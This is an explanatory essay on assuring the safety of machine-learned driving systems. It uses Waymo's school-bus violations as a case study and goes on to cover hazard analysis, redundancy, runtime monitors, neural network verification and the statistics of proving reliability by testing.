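The school-bus behaviour became a known hazard in October 2025, when Waymo's engineers investigated a rise in the rate at which its cars passed buses and found the mechanism. The company could then fix the software, keep its cars away from buses, or both. School districts in Austin and Atlanta asked it not to offer rides during pick-up and drop-off hours, according to Education Week (2026). Waymo "disagreed with our risk assessment and refused to cease operations", an Austin spokesperson said in Community Impact's *Waymo recalls software after self driving cars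 pass Austin ISD school buses* (2025).

Philip Koopman, an engineer who has worked on automated vehicle safety for about 30 years, argues in *The Waymo School Bus Problem* that the company should have excluded school buses that are loading from its operating domain until it could handle them. He seems right. Waymo narrowed its domain within days when its cars drove into floodwater the following spring, and it could have restricted operation around school buses without stopping all service, since districts publish their stops and times. Waymo's defence was that its cars did better than human drivers around school buses, but that claim needs separate evidence.

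ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), adapts both standards to AI. It focuses on machine learning and adds the idea of an output insufficiency, such as when a network labels a bus with flashing lights as an ordinary parked bus even though the hardware and code ran correctly. Much of the safety work therefore moves to the data. The team defines the range of inputs the component must handle, analyses the datasets for gaps, sets measurable targets, and validates the component again after retraining. For school buses, it might require examples at dawn, in rain, with the arm half hidden by a van, and with every pattern of lights used where the cars drive. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) explains that insufficiencies found in operation should feed back into the requirements.

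ISO/PAS 8800 starts from an error rate for the AI component and assumes that someone has already derived it from the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) argues that nobody has done this for Level 3 systems. To decide how many active buses a camera network may miss, a team must estimate how often a child is in the car's path, how often other sensors would detect the child, and how often the car would then stop in time. Each estimate is uncertain, and the permitted error rate depends on all of them. ISO already lists ISO/PAS 8800 for revision.

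### STPA: looking for unsafe commands

Accidents can also happen when every component does its job. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to find how such accidents could happen. Analysts first state the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. They draw the system as a set of controllers, including people and organisations, with the commands each one gives and the feedback it gets. They then ask how each command could be unsafe and what could cause a controller to give an unsafe command.

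The National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a good example from 12 January 2026. An empty Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for an oncoming school bus. It then sent remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan replied "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out.

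STPA treats that reply as a command, because it releases the car. There are four ways in which a command can be unsafe:

| Type of unsafe command | The reply "No, the bus is not active" |
|---|---|
| Missing when needed | The bus has finished, no reply comes, and the car blocks an ambulance |
| Given when it shouldn't be | The arm is still out, and the car moves off |
| Too early, too late or in the wrong order | The reply was true when sent, but the arm has since come out |
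| Lasts too long or stops too soon | The car applies the reply to a second bus behind the first |

The January event belongs in the second row. The analyst next looks for causes. The agent's picture may have been small or out of date. Several other drivers had passed, which could have suggested that the bus was inactive. The question also combined two questions. Investigators haven't yet determined the probable cause, so these are only candidates, but they already suggest a requirement that no remote reply may release the car while its own cameras detect an extended arm.

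A check of each part alone could easily miss this hazard, because the car stopped, the data link worked and the agent answered. Waymo's correction to the priority-vehicle software didn't address it either. STPA can flag causes worth guarding against, such as "the network doesn't detect the arm", but it can't estimate how often they will occur. Its results also depend on how completely the analysts have drawn the system.

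### Why learned components strain these methods

All of these methods eventually produce a requirement for a component, such as "detect every pedestrian within 50 metres". This requirement doesn't define "pedestrian". A person pushing a bicycle presumably counts, as does a worker whose head and shoulders stick out of a manhole, or a child visible only as a pair of feet under a bus. A mannequin, a reflection and a life-size photograph on a bus shelter don't. No written rule separates these cases, so labelled pictures take the place of a definition. If the people who chose the pictures left out people in wheelchairs, the component's working definition may leave them out too, and no document will show the omission.

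Learned software also lacks explicit rules for reviewers to check. ISO 26262 calls for evidence about each software component, including verification of individual units, according to *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026). In a hand-written program, a reviewer can read a line such as "if the stop arm is out, wait" and follow every branch. A neural network consists of millions of numbers, and usually no single one represents a stop arm. Engineers can measure how the network handles the examples they have, but they can't tell from those numbers how it will handle others. Changing one part may also disrupt another that nobody changed, as happened with Waymo's August release. Waymo hasn't said how much of the changed prediction software was learned.

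Distribution shift is a difference between the data a component trained on and what it meets in use. Suppose p is the share of encounters that take place in the dark, and the network misses 1 in 10,000 active buses by day and 1 in 100 in the dark. Its overall miss rate is

(1 − p) × 0.0001 + p × 0.01

If 2% of the test encounters are dark, the miss rate is about 0.0003, or one in 3,400. On winter mornings, when 30% may be dark, the same software's miss rate is about ten times higher, at about 0.0031, or one in 330. Monitors that detect unfamiliar inputs help with some changes in conditions but are unlikely to help with this one, because darkness is familiar to the network and it still performs poorly in it.

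Rare events cause trouble even if the world stays the same. Suppose an object appears on the road once in 10 million miles. The 20 million miles of real driving that Waymo's software had drawn on by the early 2020s would contain about two examples. In October 2025 the fleet was covering roughly two million miles a week, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), so it would meet such an object about every five weeks. Chains across a roadway may be a real example. In May 2025 Waymo recalled 1,212 vehicles because their software could let them hit chains, gates and similar barriers (NHTSA, 2025). Rare objects are scarce in test data as well as training data, and engineers can add simulated examples only of things they have thought of.

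The Austin case is more troubling because school buses are common. The failure, however, was rare. Waymo linked 12 citations to the defect over about seven weeks. If the fleet was meeting 2,000 buses a week, that is fewer than one citation per 1,000 encounters, although cameras and police can't have caught every offence. A team could watch hundreds of correct stops without seeing the problem.

### The repair and the recurrences

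Waymo decided on a software correction on 30 October and installed it across the fleet between 5 and 17 November 2025. It filed the recall of 3,067 vehicles on 10 December. By then the company believed its cars did better than human drivers in encounters with school buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

The violations continued after Waymo gave its assurance on 5 November that the updates were in place. The Austin district counted 19 violations in a letter to NHTSA, five of them after that date, Government Technology reported. Some of those five cars may not have had the new software yet, but that doesn't explain the later violations. CBS News reported at least four between the update and late January.

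These counts allow a crude check on whether the repair worked. The letter implies 14 violations in the roughly 11 weeks between the start of term and 5 November, or about 1.3 a week. Austin had about five and a half weeks of school between 17 November and mid-January, so the old rate would have produced about seven violations. If the actual number was four, a total that low would occur by chance about one time in six even if the repair had no effect. The repair may have helped, but the Austin figures can't show that it did.

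In November 2026, NHTSA opened a query into whether the remedy was adequate, because most of the incidents it had identified came after the fix (The Straits Times, *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, 2026). The agency withheld the total (Bot Mutiny, *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the*, 2026). The defective release was in wide use for only about two months before the fix, and the period after it could be far longer, so "most" is weaker evidence of an inadequate remedy than it sounds. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March 2026, which is encouraging, though schools were on summer holiday for a good part of that time.

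The most likely reason for the recurrences is that Waymo fixed only one of the hazard's several causes. Koopman writes that many of the videos show cars that didn't visibly stop or even slow down, which the recall's explanation doesn't cover. The district's videos go back to the first week of classes in August, according to Fox 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*. If any of the violations date from then, they happened before Waymo widely deployed the release it blamed. In the January event, a person gave a wrong answer.

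The correction reads like a rule that clearing the way must not take priority over waiting for the bus. Engineers can check such a rule, but it works only if the software has recognised that the bus is active, which it learns to do from examples. Waymo needed more examples to improve this recognition, so it worked with the district to record buses' light patterns under various conditions. Ekbatani's article shows a test with Austin's buses in December, after the fleet had received the fix.

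It is still unclear whether the cars were better than human drivers. Koopman divides 24 violations by a local fleet of about 200 cars, which gives 12 per 100 cars, and estimates about 1 per 100 for human drivers. A Waymo car drives perhaps four times as far each week as a private car, so adjusting for distance lowers its figure to about 3 per 100. That is still worse than the human estimate, but the comparison doesn't account for routes or hours. The number of violations per encounter with a stopped school bus would settle this, and NHTSA has asked Waymo how many such encounters each of its vehicles has had.

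Human drivers learn individually. Koopman quotes a district police official's statement that about 98% of the people Austin cited in the first semester didn't get a second citation. In a fleet, a correction reaches every car within days, but if it is incomplete, they are all left with the same weakness.

### Would larger models trained end to end do better?

Many engineers reply that these problems come from the older practice of building such systems in separate pieces. An end-to-end model goes from sensor data to a driving path in one network, or in several that engineers train together. It doesn't have to reduce a scene to a fixed list of object types, so it can use details that a list would drop. A larger model trained on more varied material, including pictures and text not collected from driving, should also capture more about what a school bus is for. On this view, engineers should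 train bigger models on more data instead of fixing individual cases.

In 2025 Waymo reported that its models for predicting and planning movement improved steadily as it increased training computation, including in simulations where other road users reacted to the car. Those models didn't start from raw camera images, so the result is more direct evidence for the benefits of scale than for those of end-to-end design. Waymo also expanded its public service from about five metropolitan areas at the end of 2025 to 15 a year later. That would be hard if its software had to learn each city afresh, though money, maps and local staff also contributed.

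Tesla's experience is some evidence against end-to-end learning. It has used an end-to-end network for city driving since 2024, and in October 2025 NHTSA opened an investigation after dozens of reports that its cars had broken traffic laws, such as by running red lights. Those cars had human supervisors, and we can't calculate a rate from the reports without knowing the distance driven. The reports still matter because red lights are about as common and well labelled as anything on the road. Koopman had predicted that end-to-end learning would drive better in ordinary conditions but be hard to control when engineers tried to correct edge cases. He suggests that Waymo's school bus case in Austin may be an example, though he admits this is speculation. Waymo's account describes separate features for priority vehicles, which suggests a mixture of parts more than one undivided network, so the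 case is little evidence for or against end-to-end models.

The evidence from 2025 and 2026 fits the view that scale improves average driving. It doesn't show that scale removes particular forbidden behaviours, or that engineers can remove one on demand without changing how the system behaves elsewhere. Retraining can change a network's response to any input, so a team that teaches it about stop arms also has to repeat its tests for cyclists, ambulances and roadworks. Under ISO/PAS 8800, a retrained network goes through validation and approval again before it returns to service. A company that updates its software every few weeks therefore has to do this work continually.

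## Designing the system to contain its own errors

Retraining can't remove every mistake from a learned component, so engineers try to design the rest of the system to keep one wrong answer from hurting anyone. They can add a second component that does the same job, or have a simpler program take over when the learned component goes wrong. For some small networks, they can also prove in advance that certain errors won't occur.

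### Redundancy and shared causes

Redundancy means giving the same job to two or more channels, so that one can fail without the whole system failing. Suppose a car has one channel that detects pedestrians with cameras and another that uses lidar, and each misses a pedestrian once in 1,000 encounters. If the misses are independent, the chance that both channels miss the same pedestrian is

0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001

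or one in a million. Now suppose that 5% of each channel's misses have a cause that affects both, such as heavy spray from a truck. The joint rate becomes

(0.05 × 0.001) + (0.95 × 0.001)² ≈ 0.00005

or about one in 20,000, which is 50 times worse. Nearly all of it comes from the shared causes. A third channel with the same weakness would barely change the result, whereas halving the share of common causes would nearly halve the rate. Engineers therefore often gain more from making the channels different than from adding more of them.

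The first Ariane 5 rocket, launched in 1996, had two identical units for measuring its motion, and both ran the same software. When a value grew too large for the space the program had set aside for it, the backup unit shut down. The active unit shut down for the same reason a fraction of a second later, and the rocket veered off course and destroyed itself.

Separate teams don't guarantee independence either. In a 1980s experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had students at two universities write 27 versions of one program and ran each version on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, partly because some inputs were hard for everyone. Two neural networks can share a weakness in the same way if their training images have the same gaps. Redundant sensors also don't protect against errors in later stages, such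 as the planning fault behind some of Waymo's freeway incursions in May.

A system with two channels also needs a rule for when they disagree. If the car brakes whenever either channel reports a pedestrian, it misses fewer people but also brakes for every false report from either channel. With three channels, the system can follow the majority, but it costs more.

### A simple controller behind a complex one

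The simplex design, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, pairs a complex controller with a simple one. The complex controller, which may contain learned components, runs the system almost all the time. The simple controller can do much less, perhaps only brake in a straight line, but engineers can verify it thoroughly. Decision logic checks the system's state many times a second and switches to the simple controller before the system reaches a state from which that controller could not bring it to safety.

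The safety guarantee depends only on the simple controller, the decision logic and the information they receive, so in principle the team could retrain the complex controller every week without proving the guarantee again.

The US Air Force's F-16 fighters have had a similar arrangement since 2014, with the pilot as the complex controller. A computer compares the aircraft's predicted path with a map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent and the pilot hasn't reacted, the computer rolls the aircraft upright, pulls up and returns control. It acts at the last moment so that it rarely interrupts pilots who are flying low on purpose.

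For a car, the decision logic might compare the clear road ahead with the distance the car needs to stop. If v is the speed, t the delay before the brakes act, a the braking rate and m a margin, the car needs

d = vt + v² ÷ 2a + m

With a delay of 0.3 seconds and a margin of 2 metres, the limits are:

| Speed | Dry road (5 m/s²) | Wet road (3 m/s²) |
|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | 18 metres | 26 metres |
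| 65 mph | 95 metres | 151 metres |

If the clear distance falls to the limit, the simple controller brakes. When the obstacle is a moving car, the logic can subtract that car's stopping distance from the limit. If both cars are travelling at 65 mph and the one in front can brake at 8 metres per second squared, the limit on a dry road falls from 95 metres to about 42.

The formula is easy to verify, but it needs the clear distance as an input. If that distance comes from the same network that failed to detect the pedestrian, the logic will treat the road as empty and do nothing. A separate check for solid objects in the raw lidar or radar data avoids this problem, though it may also make the vehicle brake for steam or a plastic bag.

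The rule also covers only collisions. A closed freeway lane can be empty for hundreds of metres, so a car that drove between the cones could satisfy the formula until it came close to a worker.

### Other runtime monitors

The decision logic in a simplex design is one kind of runtime monitor, a separate, simpler component that watches the running system and intervenes when it breaks a limit. Ferrando (2025) explains in *Watchdogs and Oracles* that monitors can check a sequence of events against rules about order and timing. For example, a rule might require a car to remain stationary from when a school bus extends its stop arm until the arm is back in. Runtime monitoring complements proof before deployment, which usually requires a complete and accurate model of the system and its surroundings.

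Two of the projects that Farrell and colleagues describe used monitors of this kind. In a simulated warehouse, a monitor checked that an overhead robot stayed far enough from a human worker, using limits taken from robotics standards. In the space-debris project, monitors detected faults that engineers had deliberately introduced. This is useful evidence, but it doesn't show whether monitors would detect faults the engineers hadn't thought of.

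A predictive monitor estimates whether the system is about to break a rule. Ferrando suggests that language models could help by forecasting what will happen next, for example that a car will probably brake after a pedestrian appears near a crossing. Formally specified monitors would still enforce the rules. He acknowledges that a language model may be too slow for the time limits in driving, and he reports no test results for the proposal.

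### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Other monitors check whether a system's inputs resemble the data its learned components trained on. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) illustrates the possible gaps with a network that reads traffic signs. A Chinese sign is outside the operating domain of a car built for Europe. A rare European sign is inside the domain but may hardly appear in the training pictures. Even if the pictures were adequate, the network may fail to learn a sign because of how engineers set up the training.

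A detector that compares inputs with the training data has a reasonable chance of flagging the Chinese sign and the rare one, but little chance of flagging the sign the network failed to learn, because that sign resembles the training data. Such detectors can also catch hardware and software faults that distort the data. Hodge and colleagues mention blurred camera images and a temperature module that works in Celsius when the rest of the system uses Fahrenheit.

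*Adaptive Multi-Mode Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) measures how well a system detects that a car's predictions of other road users' paths have become unreliable. The system builds on a standard statistical technique that adds up evidence over successive steps and raises an alarm when the total crosses a threshold. It took an average of 8.2 steps to raise the alarm when it had information about what the changed conditions would look like, and 12.4 in the more realistic case where it did not. If each step lasted a tenth of a second, a car at 65 mph would travel 24 metres before the alarm in the first case and 36 metres in the second.

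The detector's AUROC for telling the two conditions apart also fell, from 0.95 to 0.895. AUROC is the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen unfamiliar case as stranger than a randomly chosen familiar one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect detector.

Both scores allow many errors, even though they sound high. The table below illustrates what they would mean for a simple detector that checks once a second and judges each input separately, assuming its ratings of familiar and unfamiliar inputs followed bell curves of equal width. The figures are not results from the study.

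| Familiar inputs that cause an alarm | Needless alarms per hour | Unfamiliar inputs caught, AUROC 0.95 | Unfamiliar inputs caught, AUROC 0.895 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 360 | 85% | 69% |
| 1% | 36 | 50% | 29% |
| 0.1% | 3.6 | 22% | 9% |

At 3.6 false alarms an hour, the better detector still misses more than three-quarters of the unfamiliar inputs. Adding up evidence over time makes detection more reliable but slower. The study concludes that its method is ready for deployment because the false alarm rate stayed stable even when the detector had the wrong information about the new conditions. That conclusion seems too strong without evidence of how many dangerous changes the method would catch in time on the road.

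*Gating Before Commitment* (2026) reports how often a monitor raised false alarms while trying to anticipate when other road users would depart from an automated car's predictions. On 5.86 minutes of recorded city driving without conflicts, the first version triggered nine times, or 1.54 times a minute. A revised version triggered twice, or 0.34 times a minute, mainly because it could abstain from a judgement. This met the target the researchers had set beforehand, but it is still about one false alarm every three minutes, and with only two events the true rate could easily be twice as high.

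How much a false alarm matters depends on what the car does next. If it stops, passengers will soon give up on the service, and drivers behind may hit the car. If it slows by 5 mph and leaves a larger gap, its designers can use a much more sensitive detector. But this milder response protects less when the danger is real, so a sensible design slows the car at the first sign of trouble and brakes hard only on stronger evidence.

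### What formal verification proves

A test checks one input. Formal verification proves that a network behaves correctly for every input in a stated region. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) defines the problem as follows. For a network f, a set of inputs X and a required property ψ, the tool must show that

for every x in X, ψ(f(x)) is true

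or find a counterexample, an input in X that breaks the property.

Suppose one unit in a network calculates 2x₁ − x₂ and replaces any negative result with zero. If x₁ lies between 0.4 and 0.5 and x₂ between 0.1 and 0.3, the output must lie between 0.5 and 0.9. A verification tool can therefore prove with two subtractions that the output stays below 1 for all of the infinitely many inputs in those ranges. In a real network, the tool carries such bounds from layer to layer. The bounds loosen along the way, so the tool often has to split the input region into smaller pieces and repeat the work on each. The number of pieces can grow very rapidly with the size of the network.

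An annual competition tests the progress of neural network verification tools. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reported 8 teams and 25 sets of problems, and *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reported 11 teams and 30 sets.

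Tools for verifying neural networks do best on small networks with few inputs. One set of problems uses 45 networks that advise an aircraft which way to turn to avoid another. Each network has about 13,000 parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and five inputs, such as the distance to the other aircraft. A typical property is that the network never advises "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is directly ahead and approaching. Three tools settled all 186 problems, with a limit of less than two minutes per problem. They proved that the property held in 139 cases and found a counterexample in the other 47. When researchers first posed these problems, some took days and others never finished.

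For images, the usual property to verify is local robustness, meaning that the network's label for a picture stays the same under any sufficiently small change to the pixels. Ladner and colleagues give results on pictures only 32 pixels wide, for networks trained specifically to be easy to verify.

| Network and permitted change | Correct on ordinary pictures | Correct and proved robust | Tool ran out of time |
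|---|---|---|---|
| Standard network, up to 2 steps | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| Wider network, up to 2 steps | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| Standard network, up to 8 steps | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |

A change of two steps is practically invisible, yet the tool could prove robustness for only two-thirds of the pictures. The network trained to withstand larger changes gets over 40% of ordinary pictures wrong, which would make it useless for driving. The wider network is slightly more accurate, but the tool ran out of time on it more than twice as often.

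The tools can prove some properties of larger networks. On image classifiers with 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters, the winning tool proved 127 of 200 robustness properties and disproved 33. The tool's own developers had proposed this set of problems and left out the easiest cases. But these properties are much narrower than what a driverless car needs. In one set of problems, the property to be proved is that a network still recognises an object after the camera moves by as little as a hundredth of a millimetre. Nobody can write "detects every pedestrian" as a property like this, because there is no written definition of a pedestrian.

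Some verification tests use properties that are closer to a real safety requirement. For several small control networks with 1,000 to 4,000 parameters, the tools had to determine whether a safety condition held in every state the system could be in. The best tools proved that it held in six cases and disproved it in the other six. Verification is therefore more promising for a simple backup controller than for the network that interprets the camera images.

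The tools also make mistakes. The fourth-place tool returned 94 results that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, while the winner returned one. Many tools also assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers, so a result very close to the limit may not hold on the real machine. Ladner and colleagues want future tools to supply proofs that a separate program can check.

### Safety nets in aviation

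Christensen, Stefani and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center avoid the difficulty of proving a neural network correct by storing the right answer wherever the network is wrong. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) applies this method to aircraft collision avoidance, where engineers already have a table of the best advice for each situation. The full table needs at least 4 gigabytes of memory, but a current flight computer has about half a gigabyte.

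The researchers trained small neural networks to reproduce the table, then ran them on every entry. Wherever a network gave the wrong advice, they saved the correct answer in a small lookup table, the safety net. In use, the system checks the safety net first and uses the network only if the situation isn't there.

| | Turn left or right | Climb or descend |
|---|---|---|
| Entries the networks got right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
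| Memory for networks and lookup table | 4.8 MB | 223 MB |

The combined system matches the original table on every entry, however poor the networks are, because a worse network only makes the lookup table larger. This guarantee applies only to a grid of points. The turning system has 41 values for the direction of the other aircraft, an average of 9 degrees apart, and rounds any direction in between to the nearest one. An earlier version of the idea came with a proof of agreement over continuous regions, but only for a narrower set of situations. The guarantee also covers only agreement with the table, so any bad advice in the table remains.

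Christensen and colleagues used simplified versions of the real collision-avoidance systems. In the turning version, both aircraft always fly at 200 feet per second, and the researchers warn that a full system would be considerably larger. The method also can't be extended to cameras, because there are 256³⁰⁷² possible 32-by-32-pixel colour pictures, too many for a table to list the right answer for each.

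Aviation grades software by the harm its failure could cause, from level A (catastrophic) to level E (no effect on safety). Christensen and colleagues cite earlier work that fitted learned components into the conventional assurance process up to level C, for selected uses such as reading runway signs. That work demonstrated an engineering process, and approval for service is a separate decision. They conclude that the standard methods aren't sufficient for more critical functions such as collision avoidance, where wrong advice could steer two aircraft into each other. Safety nets may offer a way past level C for functions that engineers can write out as a table, but most of what a driverless car does can't be written out that way.

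### When stopping is safe

All of these designs can detect or limit an error, but the system still has to respond to it. On a quiet street, a car can brake to a stop and wait for advice from a remote worker. At 25 mph, a driver behind who takes 1.5 seconds to react needs about 29 metres to stop, and drivers there expect delivery vans and parked cars in the way.

At 65 mph, the same driver needs about 128 metres to stop, and on a curve or behind a truck they may not have that much room. A car that fails on a freeway should therefore leave the traffic lanes. If that takes ten seconds, it covers up to 290 metres. During that time it still has to steer, brake and detect the cars beside it, so it needs backup power, brakes, steering and sensors that won't fail from the same cause. If there is no shoulder, it may have to drive to the next exit.

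This undermines the simplex design, which depends on the backup controller being simple enough to verify. A controller that only brakes in a straight line is simple, but one that can change lanes in fast traffic needs much of what the main controller has, including the learned components that detect other vehicles. This is probably one reason driverless cars reached freeways years after city streets.

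Aircraft can rarely stop in flight. An aeroplane has to keep flying until it reaches somewhere to land, which may take an hour over an ocean. A small drone can hover, but only until its battery runs down, and it can't land safely on a crowd. Even on its return flight, the mine-inspection drone that Farrell and colleagues describe could hit the mine's walls or equipment and, in the worst case, start a fire or an explosion. The engineers therefore ran a separate analysis of dependent failures, which looks for a single fault that could disable both the normal flight and the return.

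## Proving reliability by testing

Fallbacks and monitors stop many errors from hurting anyone, but a company still needs to know how many still do. The direct method is to run the whole system and count its failures. Rarer failures require more testing, and for deaths on the road this means driving hundreds of millions of miles.

### What a clean run proves

Suppose a fleet's failures come at a constant average rate of r per mile, and one failure makes another neither more nor less likely. The chance of getting through one mile without a failure is 1 − r, so the chance of getting through m miles is

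(1 − r)ᵐ ≈ exp(−rm)

The approximation is very close when r is small. To rule out a rate of r with 95% confidence, the fleet must drive so far that a clean run would have only a 5% chance at that rate:

exp(−rm) = 0.05, so rm = −ln 0.05 ≈ 3, and m ≈ 3/r

Under what statisticians call the rule of three, a car must complete about 3,000 trips without a failure to show that it fails less than once in 1,000 trips. A day of 20 flawless rides for journalists therefore shows little about its reliability.

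The required distance is 4.6/r miles for 99% confidence and 0.7/r for 50%. Failures during the test also increase the distance. At 95% confidence, it rises from 3/r miles with no failures to 4.7/r with one and 6.3/r with two.

The formula works only if the test conditions resemble those the system will face in service. Miles driven on sunny afternoons don't support a claim about winter nights. The formula also assumes that failures are independent, but Waymo cars entered closed freeway lanes seven times on one day in May 2026, and those failures were not independent.

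### How many miles for road deaths

Kalra and Paddock applied this reasoning to American roads in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a RAND Corporation study. In 2013, there were 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles driven. The times in brackets are for 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph.

| What the company wants to show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
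|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human one, after a clean run | 275 million miles (12.5 years) | 3.9 million (2 months) | 1.6 million (1 month) |
| Its own rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion (400 years) | 125 million (5.7 years) | 51 million (2.3 years) |
| Rate lower than the human one, if it is truly 20% lower | 11 billion (500 years) | 161 million (7.3 years) | 65 million (3 years) |

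The first row uses the rule of three. The second accounts for chance variation in the number of deaths. If a fleet has x deaths, the uncertainty in its death rate is about 1.96/√x as a share of the rate, so a company that wants 20% precision needs data on (1.96 ÷ 0.2)² ≈ 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. The third row gives the distance at which a fleet 20% safer than human drivers has an 80% chance of passing the test. For a fleet only 5% safer, the distance is 215 billion miles.

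Google's test fleet at the time was 55 cars, which had driven about 1.3 million miles in six years. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not "drive their way to safety" before release. People still use the argument. *AI vs. Human Drivers* (2025), by the security writer Bruce Schneier, quotes their claim that existing fleets would need tens or hundreds of years of driving.

That claim was right about the fleets of 2016 but is now out of date. The newsletter Understanding Robots reports that Waymo says its cars had driven more than 270 million miles without a driver by the end of July 2026, almost exactly the distance in the first row. Waymo reached that distance by putting thousands of cars into service, though, so the result still holds for a company that wants proof before it launches.

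The billions of miles in the last row also apply only to a fleet that is slightly better than human drivers. A company can prove a larger improvement in far fewer miles. If its fleet had 80% fewer deaths, it would have about an 87% chance of proving the fleet better than human drivers in a 580-million-mile test that allowed up to two deaths.

Kalra and Paddock chose assumptions that keep the required test distances short. They treated the death rate for human drivers as fixed and exactly known, although it had fallen since 1994, when it was 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles. It is now about 1.2. Comparing a system with a rate that is uncertain and changing requires more test miles.

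### The older results for software

Aerospace engineers had faced the same problem decades earlier. By the rule of three, a manufacturer would need three billion hours without a failure to demonstrate that a system meets aviation's limit of one failure in a billion flight hours. That would take about 340 years with 1,000 copies of the system running day and night.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA considered a still stricter case, a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such a system would run for about ten billion hours on average before failing. Even with 10,000 copies on test, the first failure would take an average of 114 years to appear, and one failure is too few for a precise estimate. Butler and Finelli called a system "ultrareliable" if it fails less than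 once in ten million hours. American drivers, averaging 30 mph, cause roughly four deaths in that time, so a car that only has to match them doesn't quite need to be ultrareliable. This is one reason a big taxi fleet can collect evidence that an aircraft manufacturer can't.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what a failure-free past promises about the future. Their observer starts with no opinion about the failure rate and gives every rate equal weight. After t₀ hours without a failure, low rates look more likely than high ones, and averaging over all of them gives

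chance of another t hours without failure = t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t)

A program that has run for some time without failing has an even chance of running for the same length of time again without failing. After 1,000 hours without a failure, it has an even chance of lasting another 1,000 hours and about one chance in 1,000 of lasting another million. To have an even chance of running for a billion hours without failing, it must already have done so for a billion hours.

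An observer who starts with good reasons to trust the program can reach a stronger conclusion, but most of the confidence then comes from those reasons rather than from the testing. Littlewood and Strigini calculated that someone who tests a program for 1,000 hours can conclude that it has even odds of running for a million hours without failure only if they believed roughly that before the test.

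A limit of one failure in a billion hours is still a sensible goal. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, point out that it gives a fleet of 1,000 aircraft about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and an aircraft has many critical systems. Regulators wanted this reliability but couldn't measure it in advance, so they required careful development methods instead. Littlewood and Strigini object that good practice doesn't guarantee an ultra-reliable product and that the industry had collected little evidence of how much such practices help. They also say that their earlier paper, contrary to a common reading, never set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show, because the limit depends on the system and on how much testing its makers can afford.

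### Reliability growth and the "march of nines"

As well as counting failures, engineers find the cause of each one, fix it and continue the test. The resulting improvement is called reliability growth, and it usually slows over time. A program starts with many faults, some of which cause failures often and some very rarely. The faults that cause frequent failures show up first, so engineers remove them early. After that, each remaining fault takes longer to find, and fixing it improves the program less.

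Littlewood and Strigini illustrate this with test data from a command and control system. The times are in the units of the original data.

| Failures so far | Total test time | Estimated average time to next failure |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 6,380 | 289 |
| 80 | 20,567 | 490 |
| 130 | 74,364 | 1,054 |

Between the first row and the last, test time grew 11.7-fold but the time between failures grew only 3.65-fold. If that relationship continued, making the system ten times more reliable would take roughly 80 times as much testing.

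Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, described the problem to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2025 as a "march of nines". A system that works 90% of the time has one nine, one that works 99% of the time has two, and one that works 99.9% of the time has three. Each additional nine cuts the failure rate tenfold, and Karpathy said each takes the same amount of work. He thought Tesla had gained two or three nines in his five years there.

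The published data fit Karpathy's rule well if work is measured by faults fixed, but badly if it is measured by test time. In the command and control system, engineers fixed faults at a rate of about 170 per nine between the 40th and 80th failures and about 150 per nine between the 80th and 130th.

Butler and Finelli's data look less favourable. In one small experimental program, removing the second and third bugs cut the chance of failure about 380-fold, while removing the next three cut it only 3.4-fold. Littlewood and Strigini also cite a study of large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running, so fixing one of them does almost nothing for reliability. None of this evidence comes from driving, and Karpathy offered his rule as an impression, so the rule is best treated as a rough guide to the engineering effort.

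By the rule of three, confirming each further nine of reliability, such as going from 99.9% to 99.99%, takes ten times as many miles without a failure. A company can confirm each nine in the same time as the last only if its fleet or simulator capacity also grows tenfold. Driverless fleets have grown about that fast. Google's cars took six years to drive 1.3 million miles, and by October 2025 Waymo's were driving two million a week.

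Forecasts built on reliability growth depend heavily on the assumed rate of improvement. Perrone (2024), in *A Comprehensive Mathematical and System-Level Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle Timelines*, uses a standard power law in which the death rate after t miles is

α × s × t^(−β)

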